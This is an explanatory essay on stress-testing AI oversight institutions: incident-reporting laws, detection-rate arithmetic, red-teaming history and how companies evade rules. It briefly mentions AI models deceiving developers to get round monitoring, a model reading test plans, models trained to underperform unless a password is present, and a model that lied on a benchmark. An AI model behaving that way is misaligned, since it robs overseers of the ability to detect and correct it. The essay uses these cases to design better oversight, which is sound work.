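# Stress-Testing AI Oversight Institutions

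## What it means to test the overseer

An institutional stress test is a planned attempt to make an oversight mechanism fail, in order to find its weaknesses before anyone relies on it. An oversight mechanism is a tool for overseeing AI companies, such as a duty to report incidents or a yearly audit. The oversight institution is the body that uses the tool, together with its rules and routines. For example, it could be an emergency-management office with a reporting form, a legal deadline and two analysts who read the reports. The institution's job is to detect and correct dangerous or unlawful conduct by companies that develop or use AI.

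Testing an oversight institution means finding out whether it would notice and act if a model behaved dangerously. Most adversarial testing in AI instead checks whether the model behaves dangerously, by trying to get it to help with a weapon, deceive its operators or break out of its test environment. Good results on those tests are no evidence about whether the institution would respond to a dangerous model.

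Suppose a company puts a new model through six weeks of safety tests and the model honestly passes every one. The company's safety plan tells staff to send any sign of dangerous behaviour to an incident desk, which decides whether to notify the state. But the manager who ran the desk left in March, and messages to its address now go to a closed account. The state agency takes reports through a web form, but the form's alerts go only to one official, who is on long leave. Nobody knows about these faults because there has been no incident to report. More tests of the model wouldn't reveal them, because they are all in the reporting process. Sending a dummy report to the incident desk would expose the first one within days.

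The relevant measure is the detection rate, the share of the cases a mechanism should catch that it does catch. In the invented company, this rate is zero. It can be low even when each step usually works. For example, an engineer may have to notice an event, a manager to forward it, a lawyer to classify it, an official to read it and a superior to act. If each of them does so nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 59% of events (0.9 to the fifth power) lead to action.

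### The four mechanisms

Incident reporting runs from the developer to a government agency, after something has happened. Three American states have passed laws that require it for what they call a critical safety incident. California's already applies; those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the first of these laws, lists four kinds:

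- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm follows from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- developers lose control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
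- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A report should lead to a response, but California's statute requires little of one. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers. It *may* also review reports from the public and pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The only further step the statute requires is an annual summary with the names removed. So a test that ended when a report arrived would show whether a problem was noticed, but not whether anyone acted on it.

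Disclosure is information that a developer gives the public before or when it releases a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises these assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Usually every three months, they also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Outsiders can compare what developers publish with what they do, and the state's Attorney General can sue over a materially false statement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

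An outside evaluator examines the model, while an outside auditor examines whether the company does what the law and its own framework require. How the findings are passed on matters a good deal. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted material and writes a report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state receives the redacted copy.

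Bounties and whistleblowing depend on individuals to report problems. A bounty programme pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it, usually to the company, which should then fix it. A whistleblower is an insider who takes information to someone with the power to investigate. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior, but it covers only staff whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who complained, but it offers no reward for reporting.

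### Laws and bodies, as of late 2026

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same thresholds but a much shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Illinois followed with SB 315, whose main addition is a compulsory audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as one regulatory template that has in effect become a national standard. The laws differ mostly in their procedures, which are what a tester will be working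 on.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
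| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names two newly signed California laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The announcement also recommends baseline standards set by the state, compulsory outside testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are still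 proposals, so nobody can test the shutdown power yet, though a rehearsal on paper might improve the draft.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to check. On that reading, the whole arrangement depends on the checking, which has the least track record of any part so far.

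The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice helps developers show compliance. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a later regulation, 2026/1744, revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems, and that the Commission, its AI Office and national authorities share enforcement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body rather than a regulator, tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, evaluates models under formally voluntary arrangements.

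### Where the idea comes from

Armies tested their own plans by simulating attacks on them long before anyone tested a chatbot that way. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government that kept the colours and made the Soviet Union the red side. The term "red team" has since meant a group that plays the adversary.

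After some famous failures, the target of testing shifted towards the institution's own judgement. After misreading Arab troop movements before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit, whose name means "the opposite side", to argue against the prevailing view. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA created its Red Cell, and the US Army founded a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. All three were meant to find what their own organisations were failing to see, rather than defects in equipment.

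The method entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to act as attackers against classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" for similar work, which grew to include forged emails to staff, attempts to walk into buildings, and operations to test whether the defenders would notice an intruder and respond. These operations are very close to institutional stress tests, because the technical break-in is mainly a way to see how the organisation responds.

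In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier extends the idea of hacking from computers to law. He treats the tax code as code with bugs. A loophole is a vulnerability, a tax-avoidance scheme is an exploit, and the accountants and lawyers who search for such schemes are hackers. An amendment that closes the loophole is a patch, and legislatures patch slowly. The analogy has limits, because a computer runs a program the same way each time, whereas an official or a judge can reject a clever reading of a rule. Even so, it is a reason to treat a new statute as programmers treat new code, by assuming it has flaws that someone will find and trying to find them first.

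Red teaming seems to have narrowed when it was applied to AI. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it was once an exercise in critical thinking that extended to governance structures and a design's founding assumptions, but has come to mean searching for flaws in individual models. The change was quick. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event up to then. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testing a system already built misses the point of questioning it beforehand. They want red teams to work through a system's whole life, from the decision to use AI at all to the system's retirement, and to challenge at the design stage whether the planned oversight is sufficient, practical and resilient.

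Majumdar and colleagues' position paper offers a history and an argument, but no count of how much red teaming fits their description. The description is still plausible, because a model is easier to test than an agency. A model answers immediately and can be attacked thousands of times, whereas an agency has staff who can be embarrassed and a budget that someone may cut. Their scheme also examines only an AI system and the organisation around it, but regulators outside that organisation have their own failings and need testing too. Their view of red teaming as open collaboration, with no "gotcha" flags to capture, is hard to reconcile with any test that works only if officials do not know about it.

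### Scoring, observing and attacking

People who say they have "tested" an AI law may mean that they read it closely, watched it applied in a real case, or tried to defeat it. Each produces different evidence, and only the last is a stress test.

Prabhakar and colleagues give a careful example of scoring on paper. They compare seven countries (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. For each, they assemble the whole portfolio of official instruments, because looking only at the best-known law can miss gaps and strengths elsewhere. They break their criteria into parts and score each part on an ordered scale, with a link to the provision that supports the score. They also record the search, the missing evidence and the cut-off date so that others can retrace the judgement. They keep legal force separate from detail, since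 a voluntary guide may describe a practice more fully than a binding rule but carry no penalty. The result covers what a portfolio provides on paper, and they state that it does not estimate enforcement success.

Scoring of this kind is easy to do and repeat, and it shows which parts of an oversight system are missing. No experiment is needed to find that New York lacks whistleblower provisions, for example. But scoring cannot detect parts that exist and don't work. A scorer who applied such a method to the invented company's state would see a reporting channel, a deadline, a named agency and a penalty, and would presumably give credit for each.

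Observation means waiting for a real incident and following it through the system. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) does this with the July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which state officials found fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody can dismiss such evidence as artificial, but the observer does not choose the case or the date, and sees only incidents that came to light. Incidents that both the mechanism and everyone else miss are never counted, so a detection rate calculated from known incidents will tend to overstate the institution's performance.

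An attacker avoids this problem by inventing the case. They write the false complaint, plant the flaw in the document or make up the incident, so they know in advance what the institution should find. Auditors placed test calls to New York City's complaint line about hiring software, and because they had made the calls themselves, they could count how many were misrouted. But the cases are artificial, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth inventing. The other two activities help with that. A close reading of the statute identifies the definitions most likely to fail, and past incidents help keep the invented cases realistic.

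## Setting the test: what must be caught, who would hide it, and what counts as a pass

### From a purpose to a chain of links

According to the findings that open California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, incident reports should enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". That goal can't be scored as written, so a tester has to break it into steps. The tester supplies an event, and then five things must happen: someone notices it, someone classes it as reportable, the company reports it, an official reads the report, and somebody with authority acts. Each step can fail, so each needs its own required detection rate and time limit.

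The statute sets few of these numbers. It specifies no detection rate, and its 15-day limit applies only to the company's report. The clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes three months to notice one has not missed the deadline. A lawyer might also argue that a developer hasn't discovered a "critical safety incident" until someone has classified the event as one. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the statute sets no deadline for doing so. *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law, so a tester may have to help write the standard for assessing reports before testing anyone against it.

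The 24-hour report, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, takes a different route. It goes to an "appropriate" authority, which may be a police force, so a test that sends dummy reports only to the Office's form would not cover it.

The tester and whoever will rely on the mechanism should agree on the missing numbers before the test. Otherwise officials can call any result satisfactory. An invented specification might look like this:

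| Link | It passes if | Required rate | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A monitor or employee alerts the incident desk | 90% | 5 days |
| Class | The desk marks the event as reportable | 97% | 3 days |
| Report | A complete report reaches the agency | 99% | 2 days |
| Read | An analyst opens the report and grades its urgency | 99% | 1 day |
| Act | An official makes and records a decision | 95% | 4 days |

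Multiplying these rates together means that about 81% of events would be caught within 15 days. If each of the five links worked 90% of the time, only about 59% of events would be caught. To catch 90%, each link would have to work about 98% of the time.

Each link's rate should be the share of cases it passes on out of those that *reach* it. Multiplying the rates then gives the exact share of cases that pass through the whole chain, even when failures at different links are correlated. They often will be, because engineers tend to notice glaring events, which are also the easiest to classify. A lawyer tested on a random mix of events would therefore probably do worse than in the real chain.

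Incidents can pass through some links by more than one route. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A test of the monitors alone would miss much of how incidents are noticed. The figure also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. A link can also fail because something it depends on has failed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a dependency chain in which reporting triggers depend on definitions, and definitions depend on data that somebody must hold.

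The specification also needs a limit on false alarms, because a desk that forwards everything has a perfect detection rate. If 10,000 alerts a month include five real incidents and the desk wrongly forwards 5% of the harmless ones, the agency receives about 500 useless reports alongside the five real ones. So the test cases should include harmless events that the desk ought to drop.

### Who would want it to fail

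The developer is the obvious adversary. It may want to avoid a delayed launch, an investigation or bad press, and it knows more than anyone else about the event. Developers see the safety problems and also decide whether to escalate them, a position that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls "detection asymmetry". The classing link is the easiest for them to exploit, because a debatable judgement there may be enough to keep an event inside the company.

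A manager may hide an event from the company itself, perhaps to protect a release date or a bonus. The chain can then fail even if the board is honest. Managers know what the incident desk looks for and can often decide what reaches it. Banks have met the same problem in security testing. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) recommends simulating highly privileged insiders, because defences inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge.

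Outside attackers, such as thieves of model weights, mostly want to delay discovery. They probably know little about an agency's routines, but they could still bury a true report under false ones in California, which must accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

An AI system can be an adversary too. A model that deceives its developer while working in the company's code may have access to the monitoring software and even the test plan, so the tester should keep the plan off systems the model can read.

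The overseer's own staff can also have reason to keep quiet about an overlooked report, either because they missed it themselves or because they hope for a job in the industry. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised totals, so few outsiders could tell that a report had gone unread.

The politicians they answer to may want investment or fewer quarrels with industry, and can change the rule instead of evading it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists amendments made in response to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A tester who looks only for concealment would miss these changes, because they were made openly through ordinary lawmaking.

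### Whether hiding pays

Some weaknesses show up on paper, before anyone sends a dummy report. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they can expect. Let *p* be the probability that the authorities detect a concealed incident and impose a penalty, *F* the fine, and *G* what the company gains by hiding. A company that cares only about money reports the incident when

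*p* × *F* > *G*.

California caps the fine at $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026), and New York caps it at $3 million for a repeat violation (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Suppose that hiding an incident keeps a launch on schedule and is worth $20 million. Even if detection were certain, a company fined $1 million would keep $19 million. Because the probability of detection, *p*, cannot exceed 1, better detection cannot make the fine a deterrent when the gain is larger than the cap.

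Detection does matter for smaller gains. At a detection rate of 59%, a $1 million fine deters concealment worth up to $590,000, provided the Attorney General always sues and wins. If the Attorney General sues and wins in half of the detected cases, the figure falls to $295,000. For a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue. An Attorney General might plead one cover-up as several violations, such as an unreported incident, a false statement and a breach of the company's own framework. Those three violations would still cost the developer only $3 million in California.

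Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so *F* in these clauses is zero for small ones.

The caps used to be higher. California's bill capped fines at $10 million before the amendments, and New York's original law set caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the $20 million example, the $30 million fine could have deterred a repeat offender if *p* was above two thirds. When Illinois adopted the lower figures, its Attorney General, Kwame Raoul, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Many other places specify no penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* lists 27 provisions on serious incidents, 19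 of which state no consequence for failing to report.

One objection is that companies fear lost customers and lawsuits far more than fines. Including those losses changes the inequality to *p* × (*F* + *R* + *L*) > *G*, where *R* is the damage to reputation and *L* is the cost of liability. In the example, with *p* at 59%, the three costs together would have to exceed about $34 million. A company selling to banks or hospitals could plausibly lose that much if a cover-up came out.

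But both additions depend on the kind of incident. Reputation suffers only if the public finds out, and California keeps the reports confidential. Liability requires a victim who knows whom to sue, and there may be none when a model deceives its developer. WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm publication, notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly bar private suits under them. California's act has no such express bar, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation. People can still sue under other laws. So the reply is fairly strong for incidents that injure people and weak for near misses, which an overseer would most like to hear about early.

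Lawmakers can also reduce *G* by making reporting less harmful to those who report. India's governance guidelines do this with a national incident database in which reports carry no threat of penalty. Confidentiality in California may help in the same way, although it also weakens the threat of exposure.

Whether hiding an event is worthwhile depends on the adversary. A fine on the company may not affect the manager who hid the event, and it does not deter a thief or an AI system. Where hiding is worthwhile, the tester should assume deliberate concealment and put more of the effort into routes the company does not control, such as whistleblowers and outside auditors.

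### How many trials are enough

If officials correctly handle all twenty dummy reports in a test, that is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If a link fails in a fraction *f* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 shows that the highest failure rate not ruled out is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

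So after 20 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 15% (13.9% without the approximation), and it takes about 60 clean trials to bring that limit below 5%. The specification above would need about 30 clean trials for noticing, 100 for classing, 60 for acting and 300 each for reporting and reading. Sending 300 fake reports to an office with two analysts would mostly test how it handles a surge of reports. A tester can run the automatic part hundreds of times, such as checking that the web form delivers its alerts, and accept a weaker claim about the people.

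Small tests are much better at exposing a bad link than at certifying a good one. If reading worked 99% of the time, fewer than one in 200 ten-trial tests would produce two or more failures. The plan should fix the number of trials and the number of failures it will tolerate in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good has shown nothing. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 5% from 59 to 93.

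Testing a chain's links separately can take more trials than testing it end to end. Twenty clean trials at each of five links, a hundred in all, support the same claim as 20 clean end-to-end trials, which is that the whole chain works at least 86% of the time. The separate trials are still useful because a failure shows which link to repair. The end-to-end trials also catch faults in the handovers between links.

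This arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and the cases are a random sample of what the mechanism must catch. Twenty reports sent to one analyst on one afternoon may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Hand-picked hard cases are not a representative sample, so the miss rate on them does not estimate the overall miss rate. Suppose a desk misses 5% of ordinary incidents and 60% of subtle ones, and one incident in twenty is subtle. Its overall miss rate is just under 8%, but a test made up only of subtle cases would put it near 60%. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents they replayed to cover different kinds of harm, so those results should not be turned into a percentage either. To estimate an overall rate, the tester needs a population to sample from, such as a company's full log of internal alerts.

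Hard cases are still worth testing. Someone trying to hide an incident will make it look as much like a subtle case as possible, so the 60% is the more relevant number against a deliberate adversary. It should have its own line in the results.

### Borrowing the scope from bank tests

Financial regulators already have a procedure for deciding what a realistic attack should cover. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to run simulated cyberattacks on banks and other financial firms. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires such tests at least every three years.

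The test covers the functions whose failure would do serious damage, along with the people, processes and technology behind them. A specialist provider researches who might attack this particular firm and how. Testers then use those methods on the firm's live systems to try to reach agreed objectives, known as "flags". Inside the firm, only a small control team knows about the test, and the staff who defend the systems are not told. The control team also limits the risks, since a simulated attack can crash a real payment system.

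Britain's equivalent, CBEST, tests whether important services would survive "severe but plausible" disruption. That standard also suits invented AI incidents, because it excludes trivial and fantastic cases. These tests can reveal quite basic faults. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the 2025 analysis found that firms often failed to maintain strong configuration practices.

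For an incident-reporting office, the critical function might be "a decision on every serious report within five days". The scope would then include the form, its alerts, the two analysts and the official who decides. The list of adversaries would replace the provider's research.

The comparison fails in two places. A bank has a supervisor to guide the test, but a supervisor under test needs somebody else in that role, perhaps a legislature's auditor. The ECB rejects any "pass or fail" result because it wants firms to learn from the exercise, and one campaign every three years could hardly establish a detection rate anyway. But before the public relies on a mechanism, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough, which requires a threshold.

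### Matching methods to links

No single method tests the whole chain. Reading a statute as an opponent means looking for ways to obey its words while defeating its purpose, which lawyers sometimes call avoision. A replay applies the rules to a past incident. In a covert test, the tester sends an institution a false application, complaint or report without telling it about the test. A planted flaw is a defect the tester puts into a model or document to see whether an evaluator finds it. In a laboratory experiment, volunteers or evaluators do a controlled version of the task. In a tabletop exercise, officials and firms talk through an invented crisis in their real roles. A regulatory sandbox lets firms try products under supervision, with relaxed rules or close guidance on the rules.

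| Method | Links it can test | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text as an opponent | Class, report | Low: days of expert time | Sound duties that nobody carries out |
| Replaying past incidents | Class; others where good records survive | Low to moderate | Incidents that never came to light |
| Covert tests | Read, act; the company's incident desk if it is the target | Moderate: legal clearance and officials' time | Whether a company would report a real event |
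| Planted flaws | Notice | Moderate to high: access and a realistic defect | Flaws unlike the planted ones |
| Laboratory experiments | Notice, class, and the choice to report | Moderate, but cheap per extra trial | Real careers and real money |
| Tabletop exercises | Class, read, act | Moderate to high: senior people's time | Noticing, since the players already know there is a crisis |
| Sandboxes | Notice, class, and whether firms can follow the rule | High: months of supervision | Firms with something to hide, which can stay away |

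## How regulated parties get round oversight

A company may be able to escape oversight without concealing anything, by arranging its business so that a rule no longer applies. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe in *Red Teaming AI Policy* how firms might do this under the EU AI Act. They count conduct as "avoision" only if it follows the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose and makes economic sense for the firm.

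The economic condition limits the list to moves a real company might make. Complying with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 per system, by some estimates, while fines for breaking it go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. So a firm has more reason to avoid breaking its duties openly than to escape them, but it has reason to do both.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort these moves into three tiers by how much of the law the firm escapes. A firm that falls outside the law's scope escapes all of it. The Act covers "AI systems", which it defines as machine-based systems designed to work with some autonomy. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could add a person who glances at each ranking and clicks "approve", then argue that the software only gives advice. The reviewer may change very little, because people tend to over-rely on such advice.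 The reviewer could also sit outside Europe, so that European users receive a human decision instead of an AI output. Seed producers made a similar move when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops that had similar qualities but did not count as genetically modified under the rules.

A firm can also claim one of the law's exemptions. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so a company could label commercial work as research, publish nothing useful and later use the results in products. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules.

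In the last tier, the firm accepts that the law applies but tries to get into a less strictly regulated category. Education is a high-risk use under the Act, so a tutoring system carries heavy obligations. The developer could face fewer by presenting the same product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Chrysler similarly designed its 2001 "mini-cruiser" to count as a light truck and so avoid the stricter environmental rules for passenger cars. Yew and colleagues also say that Chrysler imported vans with rear seats, paid the lower import duty on passenger cars, and then removed the seats, though Ford is the best-known user of this tactic.

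Courts eventually rejected two of these readings. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. A US appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, and Ford paid $365 million to settle in 2024, more than a decade after it began importing the vans. Often no one can be sure whether conduct keeps to the letter of the law until a court rules, so a tester should note how long a firm could profit in the meantime.

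### What companies have done since

Yew and colleagues admit that they were mostly predicting, because the Act was new and they had found little documented avoision of it. Evidence from Europe is still thin. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems in high-risk fields, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A firm could split one hiring system into modules and claim the exemption for each. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, the combined modules would count as one system. Enzai reports that some enterprises had been building towards this workaround. Enzai sells compliance software, so its report is weak evidence that anyone did it, but the Commission evidently thought the gap worth closing.

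Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that, under the draft, providers cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if their marketing promotes those uses. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that firms relying on Article 6(3) must also document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Testers could sample systems from that database.

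American cases are better documented, and most concern rules that the companies wrote themselves. California requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so the developer is also the first to interpret the rule. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which campaigns on AI companies' conduct, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this model could not. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that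 ability, which makes the condition very hard for outsiders to check.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists further cases that the Midas Project has collected. xAI's framework required its models to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and it argued that the result mattered little for a coding model. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported this as a breach of company policy, which had no legal force at the time. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, which met the limit. That may not have made anyone safer. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

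Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update materially improves a model. In February 2026, an updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations.

Anthropic, by contrast, wrote a new document instead of reinterpreting an old one. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary safety policy. A company can reasonably be more ambitious in a document it can't be taken to court over, but a law that makes promises binding still gives companies a reason to promise less.

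Companies may also be able to avoid regulation by keeping a model in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal frameworks vary widely in whether they cover models used only internally, and that outsiders can observe few signs of such use. This approach is legally risky in Europe, where unreleased models may still fall under the AI Act, as Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

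### Gaming a threshold, or moving it

Several laws use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training* (2026), identify four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below such a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more computation each time the model answers (inference). The laws that *Beyond Training* compares attach no duty to inference computation. Yew and colleagues add distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to produce a smaller one that performs nearly as well.

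The measurement is also weak. The regimes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Hardware monitoring might help, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models developers who spread training across sites that each fall below a proposed reporting threshold. It would be hard to prove that a company chose smaller models or longer inference to escape a law, because both also make commercial sense.

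A company can also try to change the definitions that determine what a rule covers. Yew and colleagues leave lobbying out of their taxonomy, but they mention that Workday, which sells recruiting software, proposed limiting AI rules to systems that are the "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. A vendor whose software only collates signals for a recruiter could then argue that it is exempt. Lobbying for stricter rules can also serve the lobbyist. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might also hinder competitors. Schneier observes that powerful people often get a legal hack accepted as normal instead of patched. A tester should therefore ask who proposed each definition and what that party sells.

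### Ways that lie outside the text

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met emissions limits only during official tests. Their engine software monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published schedule. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the emissions controls fully, so the laboratory accurately measured emissions that were within the limits. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

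Outsiders found the excess emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly complied, so the equipment was unlikely to be at fault. The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen then stalled for more than a year with technical explanations and a recall that fixed little. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

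An AI model could do the same. Yew and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained language models to perform differently on a benchmark when the prompt contained a password. Developers use a milder tactic when they submit only their best model variant to a public leaderboard.

Companies can also get round oversight by delaying disclosures, without building any trick into the product. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the Midas Project complained in September 2026 that the company had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Until an assessment is published, outsiders cannot compare it with the company's conduct.

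A company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have usually paid the agencies that rate their bonds, and an issuer can approach several agencies and hire the most generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees can't explain all of those downgrades, since most investors misjudged the housing market too. But auditors in Illinois will face a similar incentive to be lenient, because they may hope the AI developer will hire them again the next year.

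Regulators sometimes delegate checks to the companies they oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing widened the conditions in which an automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of its technical pilots misled the FAA officials responsible for pilot training decisions about this change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of about $244 million. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

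AI developers face a similar pressure when they assess their own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

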